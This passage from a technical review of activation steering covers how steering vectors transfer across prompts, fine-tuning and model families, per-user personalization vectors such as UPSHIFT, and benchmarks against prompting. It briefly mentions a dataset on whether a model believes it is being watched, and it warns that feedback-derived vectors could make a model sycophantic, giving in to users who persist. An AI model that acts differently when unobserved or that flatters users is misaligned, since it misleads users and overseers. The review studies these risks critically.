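relative steerability = slope of the old vector in the new setting / slope of a fresh vector in the new setting

The slope is the steerability defined earlier, the amount that each unit of strength adds to the logit difference. A ratio of 1 means the old vector works as well as a fresh one, and 0.5 means half as well. If the fresh vector has a positive slope, a negative ratio means the old one steers the wrong way on average.

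The ratio can mislead when the fresh vector is weak, as in the second and third rows here.

| | Old vector's slope | Fresh vector's slope | Relative steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Behaviour 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Behaviour 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

Behaviour 1 has the lowest ratio but by far the most useful vector. Tan and colleagues leave out settings where the slope is below 0.25, because a ratio with such a small denominator is mostly noise. They also rescale all vectors for a behaviour to the same length. Otherwise a vector twice as long would have roughly twice the slope, and the ratio would partly reflect the difference in length. Both slopes are averages, so even when the ratio is 1, the vector can steer the model the wrong way on many individual inputs.

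### New instructions in the prompt

Tan and colleagues changed the setting by adding one sentence to the prompt, which either encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. For a dataset about whether the model thinks it is being watched, the sentences were "You believe you are not being watched by humans" and its opposite. They either replaced the default system prompt with the sentence or put it at the start of the user's message. They tested four changes of setting in each of their 40 datasets.

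| Prompts used to estimate the vector | Prompts used to test it |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | User message encourages the behaviour |
| No added sentence | User message discourages the behaviour |
| System prompt encourages the behaviour | User message discourages it |
| System prompt discourages the behaviour | User message encourages it |

Tan and colleagues describe the last two as conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Judging by their list of prompts, though, the two instructions never appear together, because the system prompt's instruction is present only when they estimate the vector and the user's only when they test it.

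Behaviours that were easy to steer in the original setting mostly remained easy to steer in the new ones. The rank correlation between the original and new slopes was 0.89 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. A rank correlation compares only the order, so it would still be 1 if every effect had halved. The effects did shrink on average, especially in Qwen, and some behaviours were much easier or harder to steer than expected from their original slopes. Steerability was also less correlated between the two models in the new settings (0.59) than in the original one (0.77).

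Directions transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. Tan and colleagues measured this similarity by comparing the model's average logit difference without steering in the two settings. Larger gaps tended to accompany lower relative steerability, with correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. These correlations are weak, accounting for about 7% and 21% of the variation in ranks.

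The gap was much better at predicting how the vectors themselves changed. Its correlation with the cosine similarity between the vectors from two settings was −0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen. So a prompt that changes the model's behaviour also tends to change the estimated direction, but a vector with a somewhat different direction often still works. Braun and colleagues found something similar with their seven types of prompt.

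This is a problem for anyone who wants behaviour the model doesn't normally show. Suppose a company's system prompt asks for polite, cautious answers, and a user wants blunt ones. A vector for bluntness estimated without that system prompt comes from a setting where the model is already blunter, so it may transfer worst where the user most needs it. The problem comes from the difference between the two settings rather than the rarity of the behaviour, so an obvious remedy is to estimate the vector with the company's system prompt in place.

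Adding a sentence is also a mild change. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions and had the same two-answer format. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested a larger change by prompting a model to adopt different personas. It reports that a probe for the model's own preferences still worked across personas, but better for some pairs than for others.

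### From short questions to summaries and emails

Subbiah and colleagues tested their 36 style vectors on a new task. They had built and tuned the vectors on short questions such as "How can someone improve their public speaking skills?", and then used them while the model wrote the summaries and emails of the PLUME benchmark.

Many preferences weakened, more of them in summaries than in emails. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a distinctive style is less natural in summaries because they are usually impersonal. Second-person narration and a structure of headers and sub-headers transferred poorly in both models. But tweet style scored much higher than it had on the short questions.

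Headers and tweet style belong to the same imaginary user, who wants summaries of forum posts, so different source documents can't explain why headers fell and tweet style rose. The length of the text might explain it, because a short summary already resembles a tweet and has little room for headers. Tweet style was also among the ten weakest preferences on the short questions in both models, so it had more room to improve than most.

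The fall in second-person narration may have little to do with the vector. Most people who explain how to improve at public speaking address the reader as "you", and so do chat models, so the score on the short questions may have been high even without steering. Subbiah and colleagues define the transfer gap as the steered score on short questions minus the steered score on the new task. This gap doesn't separate the vector's effect from the model's default style.

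The judge changed along with the task, from GPT-4.1-mini, which scores from 0 to 100, to GPT-4o, which scores from −2 to 2. Rescaling the second range so that −2 becomes 0 and 2 becomes 100 makes the ranges match, but the judges may still score the same text differently. For example, GPT-4.1-mini might give 40 to a summary with a single rhetorical question, while GPT-4o gives it 1, which becomes 75. The gap therefore combines the effects of the new task and the new judge, and either could produce a gain like the one for tweet style.

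Some of the loss would probably have occurred on new short questions too, because the search picked the settings that scored highest on a small set of them. A better experiment would use the same judge throughout, score the unsteered model on both tasks, and estimate a new vector from summaries. That would show how steerable the two tasks are relative to each other, which the existing results can't. The existing results do show that a good score on short questions is not enough to rely on a vector for another task.

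*Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) found that a trained vector transferred better between languages that the model represents similarly, and that the vector worked best when the test texts resembled the training texts. This is a reason to build a vector for a writing preference from the kind of text it will later steer.

### After fine-tuning

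Companies often train a model further after releasing it, and users do the same with open models. Glass and colleagues tested whether steering for short answers survives this. They built the steering into the weights, so that each layer writes more strongly along a "brief answer" direction d (a vector of length 1):

W′ = W + a d dᵀW

W is a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, and a is the strength of the edit. The edit multiplies whatever the layer already writes along the direction d, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector regardless of the layer's output. The edit can therefore strengthen an existing tendency towards brevity but can't create one.

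They then trained five steered models in two ways. One was supervised training on example answers from OpenOrca, a large set of general instructions, and the other was RLHF. To measure brevity, they asked 300 questions that invite long explanations, each with a request for a very brief summary. The table gives the average answer length in tokens.

| Model | Original | Steered | Steered, then supervised training | Steered, then RLHF | RLHF without steering |
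|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 131.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 | 121.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 30.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 | 111.6 |

Glass and colleagues divide the reduction in answer length after training by the reduction before it. On average, the models kept 73% of the effect after supervised training and 103% after RLHF. The three Llama models kept all of it or more after supervised training, while Qwen kept 29% and SOLAR kept none. Qwen's answers were very short to begin with, so its percentage depends on a difference of a few tokens.

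The 103% figure is too high because RLHF also shortened the answers of most unsteered models. Comparing steered and unsteered models after the same RLHF is fairer, and shows that steering kept 64% to 107% of its effect, with an average of 86%. Glass and colleagues don't report the corresponding brevity results for supervised training. Two of the Llama models gave even shorter answers after that training, so OpenOrca itself may have shortened them.

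Later supervised training removed no more than 0.1% of the edit along d from any of the models steered for brevity, yet SOLAR lost the whole effect. The training must have changed the behaviour in some other way, so finding the edit in the weights doesn't guarantee that it still works.

Glass and colleagues suspect that steering again along the same direction wouldn't bring the behaviour back, but they didn't try it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an ordinary steering vector, which is stored separately from the model, still works after fine-tuning. They recommend computing the vector again after fine-tuning, which takes little compute if the contrast texts are still available.

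Training that changes a model's character may make an old direction useless. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* tested whether the preference probe transferred between the default assistant in a 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen and a copy fine-tuned to be a sadist. The probe showed almost no transfer either way. However, the change of persona was extreme, and the test measured preferences rather than steering them.

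### Mapping a vector to a larger or smaller model

A vector from one model can't be added directly to another model's activations, because the activations may have different lengths and their entries have different meanings. The simplest solution is to run the same contrast texts through the new model and estimate a new vector, which takes minutes. Translating the old vector makes sense mainly when the texts are no longer available or the vector took a lot of compute to train.

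The usual translation is a linear map. Researchers run the same ordinary texts through both models and fit a matrix M and an offset b so that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same text. Adding v to h_A changes the right-hand side by Mv, so Mv is the translated steering vector. The offset cancels because it is present both before and after the change. If M turns (x, y) into (x, 2y, x + y), for example, the vector (3, 0) becomes (3, 0, 3).

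In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted such maps between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tested vectors that make a model answer in another language without being instructed to in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers in the target language for five of the 20 languages.

| Target language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
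|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

The German vector transferred almost perfectly both ways between the models. For Greek, the larger model's own vector worked well, but the one mapped from the smaller model hardly worked at all. Languages that are more common in web text tended to transfer better. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on mostly English web pages, which provided little data for mapping the rarer languages.

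For French, the translated vector was nearly eight times as effective as the 9B model's own vector, but only because the model's own vector worked so badly. Chen and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, which keeps such cases from inflating the results but also hides that the model's own vector had failed.

Vectors for following format instructions, which are closer to writing preferences, transferred less well. None of the translated vectors worked better than the model's own, and transfer from the small model to the large one was generally weak. Vectors for instructions about upper and lower case were the easiest to transfer from the large model to the small one. Chen and colleagues computed these vectors at the end of a chat prompt but fitted the maps on plain web text, so they suspect that the maps handle chat formatting badly. Some of the vectors also came from only about ten pairs.

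Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, report more success between the same two sizes of Gemma 2. On multiple-choice tasks from Tan and colleagues, they compared the large model's logit differences when steered with its own vector and with the translated one. The two sets of logit differences were highly correlated in most tasks.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because steered scores can correlate perfectly even when one vector has no effect. Suppose three questions have logit differences of −4, 0 and 4 without steering. A good vector adds 1 to each, and a useless one adds nothing. The steered scores are then (−3, 1, 5) and (−4, 0, 4), which are perfectly correlated. Bello and colleagues also report that the scores were close in absolute terms, which is more informative if the steering effects were large. Relative steerability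 would have tested the transfer more directly.

The formula for the translated vector also includes the offset b, which should have cancelled. If the experiments used this formula, every translated vector contained the same extra component, whatever behaviour it was for.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) builds a map between models from the vectors that each model stores for its output tokens. In most cases, steering vectors mapped from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter model.

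### Mapping a vector to another model family

Models from different companies differ in training data and tokenizers as well as size. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, compare directions across model families without fitting a map between them. They run the same 300 prompts, called anchors, through every model. They then describe a direction by 300 numbers, which are its cosine similarities with the model's anchor activations after subtracting the average anchor activation. Every model gives a list of the same length, so lists from different models can be compared or averaged. To build a steering vector for a new model, Kim and Han multiply each of its anchor activations by the corresponding number and add the results.

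For ten behaviours, the lists from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had an average cosine similarity of 0.79, but Gemma's similarity to the other four was only 0.19. Steering also worked in some cases, raising refusal rates by up to 46 percentage points in a model without using that model's own refusal vector.

The 0.79 probably overstates the agreement, because Kim and Han chose each model's layer to make the directions from different families as similar as possible. Choosing layers this way also requires the new model's own directions, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

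Some of the contrasts are confounded too. For toxicity, the positive examples are toxic online comments and the negative ones are news articles, so agreement between the models may reflect the difference between comments and news rather than toxicity. In the four similar families, a classifier separated the positive and negative examples of toxicity almost perfectly. It did less well on sentiment and on anger versus joy, where both sets of examples came from the same dataset.

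*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) translates vectors through a dictionary of features that two models share. A sycophancy vector from Llama had a very similar effect in Qwen.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) made the most careful comparison, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They fitted linear maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on 12,800 neutral texts and measured the equivalent of relative steerability for a new model instead of a new prompt. Before comparing two vectors, they adjusted the strengths until both changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so that neither could look better just because it disturbed the model more.

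The translated vectors for truthfulness and sentiment kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the new model's own vectors. For a third concept, steering the model to say that it doesn't know an answer, the range was 30% to 79%. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. Nine of the twelve combinations for truthfulness and sentiment did not clearly fit any of their categories, mostly because the steering result fell between 50% and 80%.

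Probes transferred better than steering vectors. They kept 81% to 91% of their accuracy above chance, and in 11 of the 12 combinations this was a larger share than the steering vector kept. However, the two percentages measure different things, and a probe with near-perfect accuracy can lose a lot of separation between the groups while its accuracy barely falls. On a scale with no upper limit, probes kept 65% to 79%, still more than steering in nine combinations. The 12 combinations also aren't independent, because they come from only three models.

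Some of the loss may come from the maps rather than from real differences between the models. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A map fitted on texts more closely related to the preference might therefore preserve more of the steering effect.

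## Building a direction for one user and testing it on others

Nearly every vector so far started from a preference that someone could name, such as "formal" or "budget". People often can't say exactly what they want, but they leave records, such as reviews they wrote or conversations where they asked a chatbot to redo an answer. Several methods turn one person's record into a steering vector. The vector can also capture the topics that person happened to write about and habits that most people share. The most direct test of how personal a vector is would be to use it for somebody else, but few studies do this.

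### A person's texts against a model's

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, introduced a method called StyleVector. For each text yᵢ that a user wrote, they take the request xᵢ that it answers (for a headline, the article) and have GPT-3.5 answer the same request. The model's answer ŷᵢ should have similar content but not the user's style. The vector is the average difference over the user's N texts:

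v = (1/N) Σ [ h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ) ]

Here h is the activation at the last token of the text. The estimator is the same as for labelled pairs, with the user's own texts as the positive examples.

The experiments tested Llama-2-7B-chat on LaMP and LongLaMP, two benchmarks that compare a model's text with what the user wrote. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which range from 0 to 1 and measure how many words two texts share in the same order. Retrieval means putting some of the user's past texts in the prompt, and fine-tuning means training a small add-on to the model for each user.

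| Task | Unsteered | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
| Posts on a topic | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Product reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.145 |
| News headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Paper titles | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.137 |
| Tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.283 |

StyleVector did best on every task, but its improvement over the unsteered model ranged from 0.2% for abstracts to 26% for paper titles. It needs 0.01 megabytes per user, compared with 17 for fine-tuning. In one example, a user's headlines often had a colon and the words "Tips for", and the steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents".

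However, a person wrote all the positive examples and GPT-3.5 wrote all the negative ones, so the vector also contains whatever distinguishes human writing from a model's. This shared part could be large. In *SV-Detect*, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) built a detector from directions between human and AI text. The detector was trained on one language model's output and recognised the output of others with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) above 92 out of 100. They didn't steer with these directions, but the result shows that many human texts differ from AI texts in a similar way.

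Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell a user's texts from GPT-3.5's at every layer, and they interpret this as evidence that the model encodes each user's style. But the classifier didn't have to tell one user from another. They also didn't test one user's vector on a different user, so their results can't show how much of the improvement is specific to that user.

A similar problem appears in work that splits an author's style into several directions. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had a model rewrite an author's text to reverse one aspect at a time, such as tone or perspective, and computed a direction for each aspect. All the directions shared a strong component, which Tran and colleagues call the author's "backbone", though they acknowledge that it may partly reflect the model that did the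 rewriting. With that component removed, 60% of the pairs of directions pointed in partly opposite ways, so a plain average cancels some of the style. On Reddit posts and tweets, a weighted combination of the directions matched the author's style better than a single vector did on all three automatic measures.

### SteerX: selecting the personal words

Much of what people write is boilerplate. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, try to remove it by scoring every token t in a user's text:

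Δ_t = log p(t | the user's other texts) − log p(t | no other texts)

They keep tokens that score at least 0.7 or 1, depending on the task, which means that the user's other texts make the token at least 2 or 2.7 times as probable. A language model then turns the selected tokens into a description sᵢ of the user's style. The new vector averages

γ h(yᵢ) + (1 − γ) h(sᵢ) − h(ŷᵢ)

over the user's texts. With γ at 0.1 or 0.4, the description has more weight than the text itself.

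They also tried the descriptions with a method that shifts logits much as Linear Alignment does, but uses the user's texts instead of a preference prompt. The next table gives METEOR scores, which also measure word overlap, for two Qwen3 models. All methods below the first row also had two of the user's past texts in the prompt.

| Method | 8B, reviews | 8B, posts | 14B, reviews | 14B, posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
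| No user data | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.195 |
| Past texts only | 0.209 | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.222 |
| StyleVector | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.220 | 0.215 |
| StyleVector with SteerX | 0.214 | 0.194 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| Logit shift | 0.217 | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.224 |
| Logit shift with SteerX | 0.224 | 0.209 | 0.224 | 0.233 |

Most of the improvement came from the two past texts. StyleVector added almost nothing for reviews and slightly lowered the scores for posts. SteerX raised StyleVector's score by at most 0.004 and lowered it slightly in one case, but its gains were larger for the logit shift.

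The gain may be small partly because a description of someone's style isn't written in that style. The earlier risk-taking experiments showed that vectors from descriptions of a behaviour may not produce the behaviour. The token score also compares the user's texts with no texts, rather than with other people's. Anyone's film reviews would make words like "movie" and "stars" more probable, so these words can score highly without being specific to the user.

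### Fints: a vector for each request

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fints*, contrast the user with other users instead. They run the model on a past request q twice, once with relevant texts from the user's own record and once with random texts from other users:

Δ = h(q, own texts) − h(q, other users' texts)

Anything that all users have in common should largely cancel. The method records separate differences for the attention part of a layer and for the feed-forward part that follows it, and stores them for many past requests. For a new request, it finds the stored examples most similar to it and averages their differences, with more weight on closer matches:

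v = Σ wⱼ Δⱼ, where wⱼ = simⱼ / Σ sim

On headlines, Fints raised ROUGE-L from 0.130 without user data to 0.167, while the best alternative reached 0.161. On abstracts, Fints raised it from 0.202 to 0.231, while the best alternative reached 0.217. In a third test, where the model had to choose the right web function for a user, Fints raised accuracy from 60% to 85%, about a point above the best alternative.

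Matching the vector to the request contributed little. A plain average scored 0.158 on headlines and the weighted version scored 0.160, and the two were almost equal on abstracts. More data also helped little. ROUGE-L on abstracts was 0.224 with about 6 records per user and 0.227 with about 59. Du and colleagues rightly present this as an advantage for new users, but it would also happen if much of the effect were common to all users, because a few examples are enough to estimate something that everyone shares.

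Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, compared StyleVector and Fints on Llama-3-8B. StyleVector had the higher ROUGE-L on three of four tasks, and Fints was slightly ahead on the fourth. Their method, GLASS, beat both on all four. GLASS adds two vectors: the user's average activation, passed through a sparse autoencoder, and a contrast for the current type of request. They subtract nothing from the user's average, so it must include much that all texts have in common. Even so, removing the average lowered the headline score from 0.164 to 0.138, a larger drop than removing the contrast, which lowered it to 0.155.

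Fints has a different problem. It contrasts texts by the user that are relevant to the request with random texts by other users, so the two sets differ in topic as well as author.

To measure how much this can matter, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, trained small add-ons that let a model use the articles a person has written when it sorts news articles into categories. They then swapped these histories between people.

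| History given to the model | Accuracy | Advantage of the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and content | 78.4% | 0.9 points |

For people whose data was not used in training, their own history had an advantage of only 0.65 points over a similar user's, and the uncertainty range included zero. This result comes from trained add-ons on a sorting task, not steering vectors, but comparing a user's steering vector with a random user's could exaggerate how personal it is in the same way.

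### UPSHIFT: a vector from feedback

How people write may differ from how they want an assistant to answer. Someone who types short messages may want long explanations. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, therefore use what people say after seeing an answer, such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation". In each of a user's S past conversations, they subtract the activation for the first answer from the activation for an answer that followed feedback, and then take the average:

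v = (1/S) Σ (h_after − h_first)

For a new request, the method adds αv to the activations while the model writes. The method has four versions. The later answer is either the one after the first follow-up or the last one in the conversation, and the activation is either taken at that answer's first token or averaged over all its tokens.

A single difference contains more than the user's preference, because the user may also have corrected a fact or changed the subject. The method assumes that these other changes vary between conversations and cancel out, like the accidental differences between contrast pairs.

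Some changes recur in every conversation for every user. The later answer always comes deeper in the conversation and responds to an earlier answer and a request. Averaging keeps these effects along with any real preference. Wang and colleagues say they control for conversation depth but report no result for that control.

The first test used PrefEval, a benchmark in which the user reveals a preference, a long unrelated conversation follows, and the model then has to respect the preference. It has 1,000 multiple-choice examples and 1,000 in which the model writes an answer for a judge model to check. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy.

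| Strength α | Choosing an answer | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 78.4% | 68.8% |
| 0.02 | 78.5% | 71.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.6% | 76.4% |
| 0.07 | 83.4% | 76.1% |

At a strength of 0.05, accuracy improved in all seven subject areas in both formats. For written answers, the gain ranged from 4 points for travel to almost 11 for pets. But the unsteered model already followed the preference in 69% of its written answers, so it must usually have had access to it. This test therefore shows that steering can strengthen a preference already in the conversation, but not whether the method can discover one from a person's feedback.

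### Forty simulated users

To test that, Wang and colleagues built 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles, which describe people's careers but not what kind of answers they prefer. A language model played each user in 60 conversations about trending topics with Qwen3-8B and again with Qwen3-32B. Neither Qwen model saw the profiles.

The steered and unsteered models then answered questions on ten new topics per user. DeepSeek-V4-Pro received the user's profile and compared the answers in pairs, without information about which method produced each one. It could choose one answer, both or neither. Each version of the method appeared in about 60 comparisons per user.

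Wang and colleagues report Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of D points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with ties normally counted as half a win. Every steered version had a higher average rating than the unsteered model, for both model sizes. The best one used the last answer in each conversation, averaged over all tokens, and a strength of 0.05. It raised the average rating from 1364 to 1605 on the 8B model and from 1342 to 1592 on the 32B model. The topics were new, so the effect was not confined to the subjects of the original conversations.

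### How much of the gain is personal

Wang and colleagues then steered the model with vectors from the wrong users, which the other studies had not done. The first two rows below show win rates converted from their Elo differences. The third row is a calculation that assumes the differences from the two tests can be subtracted.

| Comparison | Qwen3-8B | Win rate | Qwen3-32B | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
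| Own vector against no steering | 241 | 80% | 250 | 81% |
| Own vector against other users' vectors | 32 to 72 | 55% to 60% | 37 to 105 | 55% to 65% |
| Other users' vectors against no steering (calculated) | 169 to 209 | 73% to 77% | 145 to 213 | 70% to 77% |

Based on these numbers, another user's vector would still beat the unsteered model about three times out of four, and between 58% and 87% of the Elo gain would be common to all users. The rest seems specific to each user, since the user's own vector did better than other users' vectors at every setting.

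A shared improvement is still useful, but it doesn't require a separate vector for each person. The developer could average many users' vectors and apply the result to everyone, or describe the common preference in the system prompt.

The exact share is uncertain. The comparison with other users' vectors covered only five of the 40 users, each tested with vectors from five others. The ranges in the table span different versions and strengths, so they don't show how much the result would vary with another five users. The gains of 241 and 250 come from all 40 users, but they are probably slightly too high because they are for the best version. Elo ratings also depend on the opponents in each test, so subtracting them gives only a rough estimate. If some of the other users had similar careers, their vectors would have suited the tested users unusually well.

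Wang and colleagues also compared each vector with its reverse. Adding the vector beat subtracting it by about 240 Elo points on the 8B model and 282 on the 32B model, or 80% and 84% of the time. A direction shared by all users would also beat its reverse, so this result doesn't show that the direction is user-specific, though they take it as further evidence that it is. Suppose two users have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first entry represents what everyone wants and the second is personal. Reversing either vector changes the shared 3 to −3, so the reversed vector would do badly even if the personal entry were zero.

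The better test is to subtract the average of all users' vectors, here (3, 0), and steer with what remains, here (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are entirely personal. Comparing a model steered with the average vector to the unsteered model would also measure the shared part. The paper reports neither test, and it gives no results for the random vectors and checks of general ability that it lists among its contributions.

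### Simulated users and a simulated judge

Both the users and the judge were language models prompted with the same profile. If both associate engineers with technical detail, the judge will score the steered answers higher for including it, whether or not a real engineer would want it. This could make the vectors look more personalized than they are.

A judge that makes little use of the profile would have the opposite effect. It would give similar verdicts for everyone, so other people's vectors would seem to work almost as well as the user's own, even if the vectors were quite personal. There is some evidence that this judge has that weakness. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on pairs of answers from which real users had picked one. With a profile of the user, it agreed with the user's choice in 59% to 64% of pairs, depending on how much it reasoned,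 compared with 83% for human annotators. When the difference was about the user's preferred style, agreement was only 52.5%, barely better than guessing. The profiles gave facts such as age, region and type of device, so the judge might do better with a detailed career history.

Other judges have had similar trouble. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models predicted which parts of personalised research reports real users had liked, and did no better than always giving the more common answer. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared personalised models using both real people and simulated users based on those people's profiles. The same design would help here, because the earlier study with 14 human users tested named preferences, not vectors from feedback.

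A vector that gives people what they want may still make the answers worse. Wang and colleagues warn that users may prefer flattery, unjustified confidence or unsafe content, and that developers shouldn't optimise for such preferences unconditionally, even if doing so raises the win rate. UPSHIFT could easily learn these preferences. If a user keeps objecting until the model agrees, the difference between the first and last answers partly reflects the model giving in, and steering would make the model more agreeable from the start. The shared part of the vectors could contain some of this agreeableness, since the model presumably went along with the feedback in most of the conversations. Detecting it would require testing the steered model on questions with known answers, to measure its accuracy and how often it agrees with a user who is wrong.

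## Comparing steering with prompting and training, and measuring the damage

Steering is worth using only if it does something that a prompt or extra training can't, or does the same thing with fewer drawbacks, including damage to the model's other behavior. Showing that a steered model writes more formally than an unsteered one isn't enough, because someone who wants formal answers can ask for them.

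### The AxBench ranking

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these options on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from a published list of sparse autoencoder features. The paper's example of a concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. They prepared 144 texts per concept, half of which expressed it. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept. The steered models answered ten ordinary requests at each of 14 steering strengths, with five requests used to choose the strength and the other five to test it.

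A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (c), for addressing the request (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A single zero makes it zero, so an answer that praises the bridge but ignores the question scores zero, as does one that never mentions the bridge. The table gives the average over the two layers.

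| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (a trained edit to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA (a small trained add-on to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| First principal component | 0.10 | 0.12 |
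| Logistic probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting clearly led only in the larger model. In the smaller one it tied with LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues count as fine-tuning although it changes activations, not weights. The gap was bigger between trained methods and the difference of means, the method used to estimate most of the vectors in earlier sections.

The difference of means and the probe were among the three best methods for detecting concepts, but again this didn't make them good at steering.

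The benchmark is an imperfect guide to preferences like "formal" for two reasons. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that its concept labels lean towards individual words and miss more abstract ideas. Its data also put the difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while Gemma wrote the negative ones in response to different requests, so the vector also contains differences between the two models' writing and between the topics. However, a later benchmark with matched pairs, described below, also found a weak effect.

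### The 2026 reply about sparse autoencoders

The low scores for sparse autoencoder features depend partly on who labelled the features. In AxBench, a language model automatically labelled each feature with a description of what it represents. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used tags that people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum.

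Their method treats each feature as a detector for a tag, such as "baseball". The feature predicts the tag for a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They score how well these predictions match the real tags, drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seem to have little influence on the output, then keep the 50 best matches. To steer, they set the chosen feature to a fixed value on every token.

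In Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, or roughly 0.6 instead of 0.17. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their original labels, and these scored about as badly as in AxBench. So the improvement seems to come mainly from the choice of features and labels. (They describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues chose it separately for each concept.)

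The paper's subtitle says that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, which is more than the results show. The features scored below prompting. The LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts, and prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on those concepts, so LoRA might have too. More importantly, AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well a method can produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with thousands of features and keep the ones that match a tag best. Their result shows that some features steer well, but someone who wants formal text needs a feature for formality, which may not exist. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than in production.

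*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes A-PSR, a trained steering method designed to imitate the effect of a prompt. A-PSR learns a direction at every layer and adjusts its strength to the current activation. The paper reports that A-PSR scores higher on AxBench than prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma models, where prompting previously had the best score.

### Combining a vector with a prompt

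*Steer Like the LLM* also reports that adding steering to a prompt consistently improved how well models followed instructions, although some models became less coherent.

Bo and colleagues tested prompting and steering together on their five lifestyle preferences. They added a sentence such as "I am an early riser" to each of their 30 questions and repeated the steering at different strengths. The sentence generally shifted the answers by a similar amount at each strength, so the effects of prompting and steering roughly added up. Prompts about the time of day had a large effect, but prompts about cost had a significant effect only in Gemma-2-9B, which is why they chose that model for their user study.

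Cases where the prompt and the vector conflict are the interesting ones. One question was what supplies to take on a family camping trip.

| Steering | Prompt asks for luxury | Prompt asks for budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | A spacious, high-quality tent with several rooms | A popular, affordable dome tent |
| Towards luxury | "Exquisite and indulgent" supplies | A spacious dome tent with a canopy for stargazing |
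| Towards budget | A choice of tents, from simple pop-up ones to backpacking ones | Used or borrowed tents |

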